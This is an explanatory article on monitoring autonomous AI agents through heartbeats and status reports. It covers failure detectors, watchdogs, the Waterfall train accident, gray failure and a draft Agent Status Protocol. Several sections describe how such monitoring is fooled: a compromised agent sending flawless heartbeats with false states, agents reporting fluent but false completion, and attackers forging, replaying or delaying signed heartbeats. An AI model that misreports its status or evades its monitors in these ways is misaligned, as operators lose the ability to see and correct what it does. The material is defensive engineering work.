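# Tamper-Resistant Liveness and Status Reporting for Autonomous Software Agents

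## How heartbeats work and what silence tells a monitor

An autonomous software agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own; in an AI agent, a language model chooses the steps. It may run for hours unwatched, so its operator depends on two kinds of message. A heartbeat is a short message the agent sends at regular intervals to show it is running. A status report gives the state of the agent or its task. The monitor is the program or person that uses these messages to judge whether the agent is running and behaving as expected.

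Liveness means only that the agent is running now. Tamper-resistant designs try to keep liveness signals and status reports trustworthy when a fault, an outsider or the agent itself could make them wrong. The basic technique, the heartbeat, is decades older than AI agents. Servers in a cluster exchange heartbeats so that when one machine stops sending them, the others can take over its work.

### The path of one heartbeat

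Suppose an agent is working through a queue of customer refunds and sends a heartbeat every ten seconds. The agent writes a small message with its name, a running number and the time. The host, which is the machine and operating system under the agent, passes the message to the network. The network usually delivers it within a fraction of a second, but sometimes delivers it late or not at all. A collector accepts the message, checks who sent it and saves the arrival time in a store. A display reads the store and colours the agent's row green or red, and an alert rule may phone someone. A person may or may not look at the display. The sending side is everything that acts before the message leaves the host, and the receiving side is the collector and everything after it.

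Silence at the display therefore has many possible causes, most of them outside the agent. A host without power, an unplugged cable and a crashed collector all produce the same missing heartbeat. If forty agents fall silent in the same second, the collector or the network is more likely to have failed than the agents. A fault in the display can also hide an agent's failure, because a display stuck on the last value it read can stay green after the agent stops.

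It also matters which component the monitor checks. *Muslim* (2026), a paper on a deployed Arabic voice assistant for questions about Islam, describes a system with a website and a separate machine that runs the agent. The agent's machine could go silent while the website kept answering every request with the success code 200, so pinging the website could not show whether the agent was running. The operators had the agent send heartbeats to a monitor outside both components, and the age of the last heartbeat now reveals an outage.

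### Running, advancing, right

An operator wants to know whether the agent is running, whether its work is advancing, and whether the work is right. A heartbeat helps answer the first question but provides little information about the other two. The refund agent may be stuck waiting for a payment service to reply while another part of the program keeps sending heartbeats. It may also move through the queue quickly but pay the wrong people.

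The fact that an AI agent is running is unusually weak evidence that it is working correctly, because a language model produces fluent text whether or not the task went well. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, describe agents that stop before the task is done, raise no error and still answer fluently. Cloud platforms run liveness probes, periodic checks that find and restart unresponsive programs. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that such a probe cannot tell whether a response with code 200 (success) contains a correct answer. The voice assistant in *Muslim* deliberately suppresses some errors to keep a conversation going. Its heartbeat stays healthy through all of them, so its operators collect errors through a separate channel.

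### Push, pull and watchdogs

A monitor can check liveness with a push design, in which the agent sends heartbeats unprompted, or a pull design, in which the monitor sends a probe and waits for a reply. A crashed agent sends nothing in either design, so the monitor has to base its conclusion on a missing message.

In practice, push and pull differ mostly in how they use the network. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft specification for reporting agent state, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) argue for push because, with pull, four observers polling fifty agents send two hundred probes per round, and every agent behind a firewall needs an opening for incoming connections. Polling also misses any change that comes and goes between two polls. Pull is still useful where nobody can modify the agent, since many programs already answer some kind of health request.

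A watchdog timer does a related job without the network. It is a countdown, usually in hardware, that the program must keep resetting, or "kicking". If the count runs out, the timer restarts the computer or puts its outputs into a safe state, with motors and heaters off. Typical countdowns run from ten milliseconds to a minute or more. Space probes and embedded controllers carry watchdogs because nobody is there to restart them by hand. Some watchdogs accept a kick only inside a time window, so they also catch a program stuck in a tight loop that kicks too often.

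How much a watchdog can establish depends on what the program checks before it resets the timer. If a background service resets the timer every few seconds without testing anything, the resets show only that the service is running and that the operating system still gives it time. A better design runs a set of checks (free memory, expected processes, files that should have changed) and resets the timer only if they all pass. A watchdog restarts the agent without involving the operator, who may never learn that it restarted four times overnight unless the watchdog also sends a message.

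### Why silence cannot prove death

A failure detector is a component that keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes what failure detectors can and cannot guarantee in asynchronous systems, which have no limit on message delay, clock drift or the time a process needs for one step. In such a system, nobody can be certain whether a process has crashed or is only very slow.

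If message delay has no upper bound, a monitor can't use a timeout to reliably tell a crashed agent from a running one whose heartbeat is late. Suppose the monitor declares an agent dead after W seconds of silence. The agent may have crashed right after its last heartbeat, or it may be running while its next heartbeat takes more than W seconds to arrive. When the W seconds are up, the monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so it declares the agent dead in both and is wrong in the second. Raising W doesn't help, because a heartbeat can always take longer than the new limit.

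A monitor can be certain that heartbeats have stopped if there is a known limit on how late they can arrive and none are lost. For example, if an agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and each one arrives within 3 seconds, a gap of more than 13 seconds proves that the agent has stopped sending. The internet does not guarantee delivery or a maximum delay, and on a busy host a process can wait an unpredictable time for its turn on the processor.

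Since mistakes are unavoidable, Chandra and Toueg described detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Strong completeness means that every working process eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. Accuracy limits the suspicion of processes that have not crashed. Neither property is useful alone, because a detector can be complete by always suspecting every process, or accurate by never suspecting any. The strictest form of accuracy, which forbids suspecting any process before it crashes, is difficult or impossible to achieve in many practical systems. So they also defined an "eventual" version, which allows false suspicions for a while but requires them to stop at some point.

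Their sketch of a working detector is still recognisable in today's software. Each process periodically sends all the others a message that it is alive. If a receiver doesn't hear from a process before a timeout, it adds that process to its list of suspects. If a message from the suspect then arrives, the receiver takes it off the list and lengthens its timeout, so that the same mistake is less likely. In a truly asynchronous system, false suspicions can still recur forever, but in many practical systems the timeout grows long enough that they stop for long enough to get work done.

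The response to a suspected failure deserves as much thought as the detector. In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms for consensus, where several machines must agree on one value, a misbehaving detector can stall the decision but can never lead two machines to decide differently. An operator who restarts the refund agent at the first missed deadline has no such protection. If the old agent was merely slow, two agents are now paying the same refunds. Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, avoided this problem by making any wrongly suspected process crash.

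### A beat every ten seconds

An alarm needs a specific time limit. In one simple design, the agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the interval in a sample message of the Agent Status Protocol, and the monitor raises an alarm when 25 seconds have passed since the last heartbeat arrived.

The monitor detects a real crash 15 to 25 seconds after it happens, plus the time the last beat spent on the network. If the agent crashes just after sending a beat, the full 25 seconds run before the alarm. If it crashes just before the next beat is due, 10 of those seconds have already passed, so the alarm comes after 15.

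False alarms happen when beats go missing while the agent is fine. One missing beat leaves a gap of 20 seconds, which is within the 25-second timeout. Two in a row leave a gap of 30 seconds, so the alarm sounds at second 25. Suppose the network loses 1% of beats, each independently of the others. The chance that a given beat and the next one both go missing is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The agent sends 8,640 beats a day, so the monitor will raise about 0.86 false alarms per agent per day on average. That is a nuisance with one agent, but a hundred agents would produce about 86 false alarms a day, and people will stop checking them.

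In 2002, Wei Chen and colleagues proposed a standard set of measures for failure detectors, which *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm* (2017) restates: how long detection takes, how long the detector goes between mistakes, and how long a mistake lasts. In the example, detection takes 15 to 25 seconds and mistakes are about 28 hours apart. Each mistake lasts about 5 seconds, because the next beat normally arrives at second 30 and clears the alarm.

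A different timeout shifts the balance as follows, with the same interval and the same 1% loss.

| Timeout | Losses in a row that trigger a false alarm | False alarms per agent | Crash noticed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 1 | 86 a day | 5 to 15 s |
| 25 s | 2 | 0.86 a day | 15 to 25 s |
| 35 s | 3 | one in 116 days | 25 to 35 s |
| 45 s | 4 | one in 32 years | 35 to 45 s |

Each additional ten seconds of timeout cuts false alarms by a factor of 100, which seems worthwhile for any agent that can't do much harm in that time. In theory, sending heartbeats more often also helps. With a heartbeat every 4 seconds and the same 25-second timeout, a false alarm requires six losses in a row, but traffic is 2.5 times as high.

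Real networks tend to lose heartbeats in bursts. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week, nearly six million in all. Neither machine failed, but about 0.4% of the messages, some 23,000, were lost. If the losses had been independent, nearly all of them would have been single, but they fell into 814 bursts. The longest burst lost 1,093 heartbeats in a row, almost two minutes' worth, and the five longest each lasted more than 50 seconds. On that link, a 45-second timeout would have produced at least five false alarms in one week, whereas the table gives one in 32 years.

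That was one intercontinental route in 2004, so its loss rate is not a guide to a modern data centre. Losses still clump there, though, because a failed router or a saturated link drops every message until the problem ends. When losses clump, very short timeouts do slightly better than the table shows, because many losses merge into one alarm, and long timeouts do much worse. Sending heartbeats more often during an outage doesn't help, because they are all lost.

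### Suspicion by degrees

A fixed timeout turns a length of silence into a yes or a no. Hayashibara and colleagues proposed that the detector should put out a number that climbs as the silence lengthens, and leave it to each user of that number to decide when to act. They called this an accrual failure detector. Their version computes

$$\varphi(t_{now}) = -\log_{10} P_{later}(t_{now} - T_{last})$$

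where $T_{last}$ is the arrival time of the latest heartbeat and $P_{later}(t)$ is the probability that a heartbeat comes more than $t$ after the one before it. The detector estimates that probability from a sliding window of recent gaps. It takes their mean and variance and assumes a normal distribution. If the monitor suspects the agent at φ = 1, the nominal chance that a late heartbeat will prove it wrong is about 10%. At φ = 2 the chance is 1%, and at φ = 3 it is 0.1%.

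If the refund agent's heartbeats arrive on average 10 seconds apart with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, φ passes 1 after about 12.6 seconds of silence, 2 after 14.7 and 3 after 16.2. If network delays become more variable and the standard deviation doubles, φ reaches 3 only after 22.4 seconds. Because φ adjusts to network conditions, nobody has to retune a timeout.

Different thresholds can then trigger different actions. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, a program that hands out jobs stops sending new ones to a worker at a low φ, reassigns the worker's unfinished jobs at a moderate φ, and removes the worker from its list at a high φ. Taking small, reversible steps before drastic ones is sensible because the evidence can always turn out to be wrong.

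φ ranks silences well, but the probabilities it implies are poor estimates of error. In the refund example, a single lost beat makes a 20-second gap, five standard deviations above the mean, and φ rises to about 6.5 if the window holds no earlier losses. That value implies a one in 3.5 million chance of a mistake, yet with 1% loss such gaps occur dozens of times a day. The week of measurements shows the same problem. False suspicions fell steeply as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, then fell steeply again only between 8 and 12, where single lost messages no longer caused them.

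The method is still in use. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, part of the manual for a toolkit for distributed programs, gives the same formula and a default heartbeat of one per second. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compares 13 detectors on PlanetLab, a research network, and finds that none was best everywhere. When crashes had to be noticed within half a second, a detector that uses both a short and a long history of past arrivals did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. Under tighter limits, the wins were spread across different detectors. An agent that sends a heartbeat every ten seconds operates far from those limits, so the choice of detector probably matters less to its operator than how the network loses messages.

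### Faults and adversaries

The theory above covers crashes, in which a process stops and sends nothing more. An agent's monitor faces a wider range of trouble:

- A crash ends the process. The heartbeats end with it, and a timeout catches this.
- A hang leaves the process in place but stuck. The beats may stop or continue, depending on which part of the program sends them.
- Someone on the network can read, delay, drop, alter or repeat messages, but holds no secret keys.
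- A key thief has copied the secret that proves the agent's identity and can write new heartbeats from any machine.
- A mistaken agent sends genuine messages with false content, such as a report that all refunds went out when a third of them failed.
- A compromised agent works against its operator, for instance because an attacker has taken over its host or planted instructions in text that it reads. It holds its keys legitimately and can send flawless heartbeats.

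A missing heartbeat is weak evidence of an attack. MITRE's *Endpoint Health Beacon*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, notes that the machine may be compromised or merely switched off. Continued heartbeats are also weak evidence that a machine is safe, because an intruder may leave the heartbeat running or learn its format and keep sending it.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

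Defences against the people on this list depend on three cryptographic tools. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value, so anyone who holds the correct hash of a file can tell whether the file has changed.

A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that sender and receiver share. Someone on the network who alters a heartbeat cannot produce the matching tag without the key. Because the receiver can also compute valid tags, a tag doesn't prove to an outsider which of the two wrote the message.

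A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. A collector that holds only public keys can therefore verify every agent's heartbeats, but neither it nor an intruder who steals its key file can forge them.

None of these tools can recover a message that someone dropped, and a thief who copies the agent's private key can sign as the agent. A valid signature also doesn't by itself show when it was made, so an attacker can record a heartbeat at noon and replay it at midnight, and it will still verify.

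## Telling a working agent from one that only sends heartbeats

A program can do several things at once by running several threads, which are separate sequences of instructions inside one process. Programmers often give the heartbeat its own thread because an AI agent may wait ninety seconds for a language model to answer. If the agent sent heartbeats only between steps, it would miss about nine during that wait.

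Sending heartbeats from a separate thread keeps them regular, but they no longer depend on the agent's work. The thread wakes every ten seconds and sends "running, healthy" without checking the main loop. When the refund agent's main loop is stuck waiting for the payment service, the operating system keeps running the heartbeat thread, and the display stays green.

If the main loop sends the heartbeats itself, a stuck loop stops sending them and an ordinary timeout catches it. But long waits then look like crashes. With a 25-second timeout, for example, a 90-second model call triggers a false alarm. Many agents avoid this with an asynchronous loop, which keeps sending heartbeats and doing other work while it waits for a slow call. Such a loop also keeps sending heartbeats if the answer never comes, so the monitor needs other evidence that the agent is working.

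### The Waterfall accident

Railways had the same problem with the deadman pedal. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned near Waterfall, New South Wales, Australia, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The official report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, found a high probability that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station, with the power at maximum. According to Research Data Australia, a separate Special Commission concluded that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest.

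The train had a deadman system, which cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes when the driver stops holding a control. The driver could hold either a twisted handle or a foot pedal. Too much or too little pressure on the pedal would move it out of its central position and trigger the brakes. The driver weighed about 118 kg, and in tests with volunteers of his build, the weight of a limp driver's legs held the pedal in position when the driver weighed more than 110 kg and had both feet forward on it. The pedals that investigators measured took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but then stayed in place until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The brakes never came on, and the train reached about 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h.

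The railway had known about this weakness for years. In 1988 an instructor wrote to the project manager that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring." Some drivers also defeated the pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 other cars they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of them.

The pedal measured force, so anything that applied the same steady force would pass the check. A heartbeat thread has the same defect because it sends the same output whether or not the agent is working.

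A vigilance control applies the brakes unless the driver carries out certain tasks, or acknowledges a prompt, within a set time. A typical cycle is a wait, a warning light, a warning sound and then the brakes. The driver has to do something new in each cycle, so a resting leg can't satisfy it. These trains had no vigilance control. The train passed a signal at full power about 68 seconds after the driver's last probable action. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the vigilance control on another local fleet would have slowed the train below its overturning speed.

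Even so, the investigators did not consider vigilance control a completely reliable substitute for a deadman system. Most vigilance devices took at least a minute to complete a cycle, and on some stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed sooner than that. An agent's operator likewise has to weigh how long a check takes against the harm the agent can do in that time.

### Watchdogs that ask a question

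Some hardware watchdogs also require a changing response. A simple watchdog accepts the same reset command every time, so a faulty program that keeps repeating the command will pass. A question-and-answer watchdog gives the processor a number as its question. Texas Instruments' data sheet *TCAN1465-Q1, TCAN1469-Q1* (2024) describes one where the processor must read the question, do arithmetic on it and write back four bytes in the right order and at the right times. Texas Instruments' *Q&A Watchdog Timer Configuration for DRV3205-Q1* (2016) describes a watchdog chip that can switch off the transistors driving a motor if the motor controller's processor fails the test.

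The arithmetic is meant to exercise the processor. Texas Instruments advises programmers to calculate each answer rather than look it up in a table, because a lookup tests less of the processor's logic. A table would be easy to make, since the question in Texas Instruments' *TPS389C03-Q1* (2022) consists of a four-bit token and a two-bit count, which allow at most 64 combinations. That is enough to catch a faulty processor, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who had recorded the answers.

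Safety standards now require a watchdog to work independently of the device it protects and to time individual tasks so that it can report one that hangs, according to *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine).

The value of asking a software agent a question depends on which part of the program answers it. If a separate thread answers, the operator learns only that this thread is running, which a heartbeat would already show. One remedy is to put the question in the same queue as the refunds, as a test job that only the main loop can pick up. An answer then shows that the loop is still taking jobs from the queue and finishing at least the simple ones.

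### The rules of the Agent Status Protocol

The Agent Status Protocol combines several of these ideas. Gosmar and colleagues published version 0.1 in October 2026 as a proposal for discussion, and no standards body has endorsed it. They report no evaluation, so there is no evidence yet of how well the protocol's rules work. They list a reference implementation and trials by independent adopters as possible next steps.

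Agents send short messages, called events, to a status server, which passes the resulting state to dashboards and other programs. When an agent registers, it declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it must mark the agent "unreachable". At the longest permitted interval, a crash can therefore go unnoticed for twelve and a half minutes. An operator may change the multiplier but may not set it below 2. Any event from the agent counts as a heartbeat, but events that other components send about it do not. The server still shows the agent's last known task, marked as stale, and any new event from the agent removes the "unreachable" mark.

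This timeout is the only compulsory check. The first optional check deals with progress. The draft recommends that heartbeats come from the main work loop and carry a progress counter. An agent can also declare a stall limit in seconds. It must then raise the counter each time it completes a step, such as sending a message or finishing a call to a tool or to the language model. If a task is in progress and the counter has not risen within the limit, the server marks the agent's health as "stalled" until a heartbeat arrives with a higher count. Tasks that are waiting for a person's approval, for input or for another agent's result do not count as in progress.

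An agent may also declare a maximum duration for a task, after which the server may mark the task "timed out". A heartbeat can carry a short activity code, such as "model-call" or "tool-call", to help a person interpret a long wait.

Another optional check is a probe. When an agent misses its deadline, the server may send one request to a web address the agent declared earlier, and any success code counts as an answer. The answer changes only the explanation on the dashboard. If the agent responds, the fault probably lies in the reporting path, but the agent stays "unreachable" until it sends an event of its own. The server can't probe agents behind firewalls that block incoming connections.

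Other components may send observations about an agent, and their weight depends on the subject:

- On whether the agent is running, the server's "unreachable" and a supervisor's "crashed" override the agent's own report until the agent sends a new event.
- On health, a peer's observation (for instance, that calls to the agent keep timing out) appears beside the agent's report but does not replace it.
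- On restrictions such as quarantine, a decision by an operator or by a guardrail, a component that screens the agent's output, overrides the agent's report. The agent can't lift the restriction, and a guardrail can't lift one that an operator imposed.

The first rule suits an agent that crashes and restarts. It also lets a single message with the agent's credentials clear a supervisor's crash report.

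Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false states indefinitely, and that no liveness mechanism alone can expose it. In their draft, they try to limit the damage by preventing the agent from ending its own quarantine and by having dashboards show its reports next to those of other components, so that contradictions are easier to see. Once the agent is in quarantine, the operator can also revoke its credential. The server then rejects the agent's events, and the agent becomes "unreachable" in the usual way. All of these measures depend on someone else noticing that the agent is misbehaving.

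### A stalled agent, minute by minute

Suppose the refund agent declares a 10-second heartbeat interval, a 120-second stall limit and a 30-minute maximum for a batch of refunds. It uses an asynchronous loop, so its heartbeats continue while it waits for a reply.

| Time | What happens | What the server records |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent starts the batch | Task working |
| 14:10:00 | A heartbeat arrives and the counter has risen to 412 | Agent busy, healthy |
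| 14:10:04 | The agent calls the payment service, which never replies | No change |
| 14:10:10 to 14:11:50 | Eleven heartbeats arrive, all with the counter at 412 | Agent busy, healthy |
| 14:12:00 | The counter has not risen for 120 seconds | Health: stalled |
| 14:13:00 | An accounting agent calls the refund agent, gets no reply and reports a timeout | The report, beside the health entry |
| 14:20:00 | The last heartbeat arrives, then the host freezes | Health still stalled |
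| 14:20:25 | 25 seconds have passed in silence | Agent unreachable; a probe gets no answer |
| 14:30:00 | The batch reaches its 30-minute limit | Task timed out |

The server detects the stall just under two minutes after the call that caused it. With a heartbeat thread and no counter, the agent would have looked healthy until 14:20:25. A loop that stopped sending heartbeats during calls would have triggered the alarm earliest, at 14:10:25, but it would also have triggered it during every model call much longer than 25 seconds.

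The stall limit has to be longer than the slowest normal step. If model calls sometimes take five minutes, a limit of 120 seconds will cause false stall reports, and a limit above 300 seconds will delay the detection of real stalls. Gosmar and colleagues recommend different limits for different types of task where that helps, although only their registration messages have a field for the limit.

The "timed out" status in the last row of the table is final, so the server rejects any later change to it. If the host recovers at 14:40 and the payment goes through, the server will still show the batch as timed out. An operator who relies on that entry and runs the batch again may pay some customers twice.

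### What the progress counter misses

The counter measures completed steps, but an agent can complete steps without making progress on its task. If the refund agent looks up the same customer every eight seconds, its counter rises by 450 an hour and the server never marks it as stalled. Only the maximum duration stops it, after up to 225 useless lookups in the 30-minute example. The draft also does not specify whether a call that returns an error counts as a completed step. If programmers count it, an agent that keeps retrying a dead service will appear to make progress.

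All of the agent's tasks share one counter, so if the agent has four open and one is stuck, the other three keep the number rising. The stall rule also depends on how the agent reports each task. A task that it wrongly reports as awaiting approval can't trigger a stall, however long it sits.

The agent also writes its own progress counter. A programmer can accidentally make the counter worthless by incrementing it in the code that sends the heartbeat instead of the code that finishes a step. AI agents have one advantage here, because the ordinary program around the language model can do the counting, so the count doesn't change if the model writes a false account of its work. Anyone who controls that program can still set the count to any value.

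A better measure of progress is a record that the agent can't write to. For an agent that issues refunds, that could be the payment provider's list of settled payments. If the list normally grows by 40 an hour and stops growing while the agent's own counter keeps rising, the agent is probably repeating steps without completing any refunds. This works less well for a research agent, which may go hours without producing anything a monitor could count.

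### Gray failure

Operators of large cloud services learned the value of outside evidence through outages. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo et al., 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to define a type of fault that health checks miss. A gray failure occurs when a system appears unhealthy to at least one of its users (people or other programs) but healthy to its own observer. In one example, the part of a service that handles requests is stuck, but the service keeps sending heartbeats.

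A heartbeat can also mislead because of the route it takes. In some Azure incidents, faults such as a driver bug left virtual machines with severe network problems. The program that managed them received their heartbeats through a helper on the same host. The helper reached the virtual machines by local calls, which did not use the faulty network. Genuine heartbeats therefore kept arriving, and no recovery began until a customer reported the problem.

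Automatic restarts can make such a fault worse. In another incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug in its resource reports hid this from the storage manager, which kept sending it data until the server crashed. The server rebooted, looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. When a detector eventually took it out of service, its load moved to other servers, which then failed in the same way. An operator who restarts the refund agent whenever it stops reporting runs a similar risk if the cause lies outside the agent.

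Gray failures often grow in stages. At first the system copes with small faults, then users begin to suffer, and the observer notices only when the system fails completely. A memory leak is a typical case. In the experience of Huang and colleagues (2017), gray failure lay behind most cloud incidents, and Li and Huang still connected it with major breakdowns in a 2024 conference talk, also titled *Gray Failure*. The 2017 paper recommends watching several signals besides the heartbeat and measuring something close to what users experience, but cautions that too many probes can burden a system that is already struggling.

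### Panorama and the evidence of callers

Programs that call a failing component are often the first to detect the fault, through a timeout, an error or a malformed reply. They usually retry or log the problem locally, so the evidence doesn't reach a monitor in time. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes Panorama, a system that collects this evidence. Panorama analyses a program's source code to find where one process or thread calls another, and inserts code there to report how the calls went. Each report identifies the caller, the component it called and what the caller was doing. Panorama then combines recent reports from different callers by a majority rule, so that one faulty caller can't cause a healthy component to be marked as failed.

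One incident that motivated the project involved ZooKeeper, a widely used program that coordinates the machines in a cluster. The lead machine kept exchanging heartbeats with the others while clients could not write data.

Panorama detected all 15 gray failures that its developers reproduced from real deployments of ZooKeeper and three other systems, taking between 0.2 and 7 seconds. The detectors built into the four systems, a research detector called Falcon and the φ accrual detector together caught only one of the failures within 300 seconds, and that detection took 86 seconds. Refining the timeout would not have helped much, because heartbeats were arriving on time during these failures.

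Panorama increased response times and reduced throughput by less than 3%. During 25 hours of normal work with ZooKeeper, it issued 797,219 verdicts. Of these, 705 (0.08%) were something other than "healthy", all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up.

These are strong results, though the team chose the 15 faults itself and ran them on a 20-machine cluster. Someone also had to annotate each program before Panorama could analyse it. The most demanding of the four programs took 65 annotations and a day and a half of work.

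Panorama's first version failed to detect that a ZooKeeper thread that processed requests had died. Callers only placed their requests in a queue for the thread, so every call still appeared to succeed. The queue had room for about two billion requests and was never going to fill up. The team changed Panorama to record such a handover as "pending" and to count it against the component if no result follows. The refund agent needs the same treatment, since a queue accepting a refund request is no evidence that anyone will process it.

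Many callers can also be wrong at once. Panorama's majority rule prevented a wrong verdict when one overloaded ZooKeeper machine reported a healthy leader as unhealthy, but not when many machines were overloaded. Panorama also assumes that components trust one another, so it has no defence against callers that file false reports.

These limits bear on whether several peers that agree should be able to change an agent's recorded health, which Gosmar and colleagues leave open. Peers that share a network or a model provider may all fail at once and report the fault as belonging to the agent they were calling. Showing their reports beside the agent's own, as the draft does now, seems safer until someone has tested a voting rule.

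Panorama detects errors, timeouts and replies with missing parts. An AI agent that stops halfway through a task and returns a fluent answer may cause none of these, in which case its caller will report a success. Panorama's test systems did not pose this difficulty. To be a useful observer, the caller has to check the content of the answer, for instance by looking up whether the refund number it gives exists.

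### Agents that do not run between calls

Some agents exist only while they handle a request. A cloud platform starts a copy of the program, runs it and discards it. Between requests, no process exists to send a heartbeat, so silence is normal. At busy times, several copies may be working under one name.

For these agents, Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a component that keeps running, such as the hosting platform or the program that hands out tasks, report on the agent's behalf. They add that this component should leave blank any state it can't observe. This is sound advice, because regular heartbeats from the platform show that the platform is running but very little about the agent. If the agent's password for the payment service expired an hour ago, the problem won't show up until the next request.

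The monitor can get more information by recording when each call started, when it should end and what it returned. If the refund agent runs at two every morning and normally takes 20 minutes, the monitor can raise an alarm if no result has arrived by 2:45. This also catches nights when the platform never starts the agent. An agent that receives only one request a week could be broken for days before anyone finds out. Its operator can send a test request every hour through the same path that real requests take, though each test requires a model call.

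## Forged, replayed and pre-signed heartbeats

Suppose the refund agent sends each heartbeat as a plain web request containing its name, a running number and the word "healthy". Anyone who knows the collector's address can send the same request from any machine. An attacker who has switched the agent off can keep its row green with a few lines of code. The attacker can also report "failed" in the name of a working agent, so that the operator restarts it in the middle of a batch.

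A message authentication code or a digital signature stops both forgeries if it covers the right fields:

- The agent's identity prevents an attacker from passing off one agent's heartbeat as another's. This matters most when several agents share a key, because the key alone can't tell them apart.
- A start-up identifier, which the agent picks afresh each time it starts, ties the heartbeat to one run. Without it, beat 500 from last Tuesday looks like beat 500 from today.
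- A counter that rises with every beat lets the monitor recognise a copy.
- The time lets the monitor reject a message that is too old.
- The status has to be under the signature too, or someone on the network could change "stalled" to "healthy" and the signature would still verify.

If all five fields are signed, an attacker without the key cannot forge a new heartbeat or alter an old one, but can still replay a recorded one. The monitor can detect the replay from the counter and the time only if it compares them with values it already holds.

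Many agents send heartbeats over encrypted web connections, which make the heartbeats hard to copy in transit. However, an attacker who can read proxy logs, message queues or backups can copy the heartbeats stored there without breaking the encryption.

### One recording, four checks

Suppose the refund agent starts at midnight with beat 0 and sends a beat every ten seconds. At 12:00:00 it sends beat 4,320, which reaches the monitor at once, and an attacker keeps a copy. At 12:00:05 the agent crashes. From 12:00:10 the attacker sends the copy every ten seconds. The monitor raises an alarm 25 seconds after the last heartbeat it accepted, so the alarm should sound at 12:00:25.

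*RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document on remote attestation, lists synchronised clocks, nonces and shared "epoch" values as ways to establish freshness. Heartbeat designs often add a rising counter or use one instead. The table shows how each check handles the copied heartbeat, using a 30-second window where a check has one. The last column covers a stronger attacker, who can intercept genuine heartbeats and deliver them late.

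| Check | What the monitor stores | Copies it accepts | Alarm | Extra delay from held-back beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | Nothing about past beats | All | Never | No limit |
| Timestamp | Nothing about past beats | 12:00:10 to 12:00:30 | 12:00:55 | 30 s |
| Counter | Highest number from each agent | None | 12:00:25 | No fixed limit |
| Nonce | Unanswered nonces and when it sent them | None | 12:00:25 | 30 s |
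| Broadcast value | Recent values and their ages | 12:00:10 and 12:00:20 | 12:00:45 | 25 s |

### Timestamps

The monitor accepts a heartbeat if its signed time is within 30 seconds of the monitor's own clock. The copy has a signed time of 12:00:00, so it passes three times and fails at 12:00:40. The monitor can avoid the half-minute delay by measuring silence from the signed time instead of the arrival time. Each copy then counts only as evidence that the agent was running at 12:00:00, and the alarm sounds at 12:00:25. However, any error in the agent's clock shifts the alarm by the same amount.

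Restarts do little harm because neither side has to store any state, but clock errors do more. If the agent's clock is 40 seconds slow, the monitor rejects every genuine heartbeat and reports a working agent as dead. If the clock is 20 seconds fast, each heartbeat stays valid for 50 seconds instead of 30.

An attacker who can set the agent's clock a day ahead can collect heartbeats dated tomorrow. Even if the monitor rejects them today and the operator corrects the clock, the attacker can send copies tomorrow at the times stamped on them. A monitor should therefore log future-dated heartbeats as a possible attack instead of just dropping them.

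### Counters

The monitor accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than any it has already accepted from that agent. It therefore rejects the copy of beat 4,320 immediately, without using a clock.

Restarts are harder to handle. If the agent's counter restarts from zero, the monitor rejects its genuine beats until they pass 4,320, which takes twelve hours. The agent can save its counter to disk, or it can send a new start-up identifier so that the monitor begins a new count. If the identifier is random, a recording from an earlier run that the monitor has no record of looks like another restart. Identifiers that increase with every start prevent this. The monitor must also keep its record safe, because if it loses the highest number, it will accept the first recording it receives.

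A counter gives the order of messages but not their age, so it is weak against an attacker who delays messages. Suppose the attacker intercepts every heartbeat and releases them in order, one every 20 seconds. The 25-second timeout never expires, and each number is higher than the last. The agent produces 360 heartbeats an hour but the monitor receives only 180, so after an hour the attacker has 180 unused heartbeats, enough to make a dead agent look alive for another hour. The monitor can detect this by comparing the count with the time since the agent started, which in effect turns the counter into a rough timestamp.

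### Nonces

In this design, the monitor sends the agent a nonce (an unpredictable value) every ten seconds and accepts only a signed answer that contains it. Once an answer arrives, the monitor crosses the nonce off its list, so it rejects a replayed copy of that answer.

With nonces, the agent needs no clock or stored state, and the monitor only has to time its own challenges. If either side restarts, any open challenges are lost and the exchange continues with the next one. An attacker can delay an answer until the nonce expires, but the monitor can keep that period short because a nonce only has to last for a round trip and doesn't have to allow for disagreement between two clocks, as a timestamp window does. Three seconds would be enough on most networks.

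Nonces don't prevent replay if they repeat. If an operator restores a monitor from a virtual machine snapshot, the monitor may generate the same "random" nonces again, and an attacker who recorded the earlier answers can reuse them.

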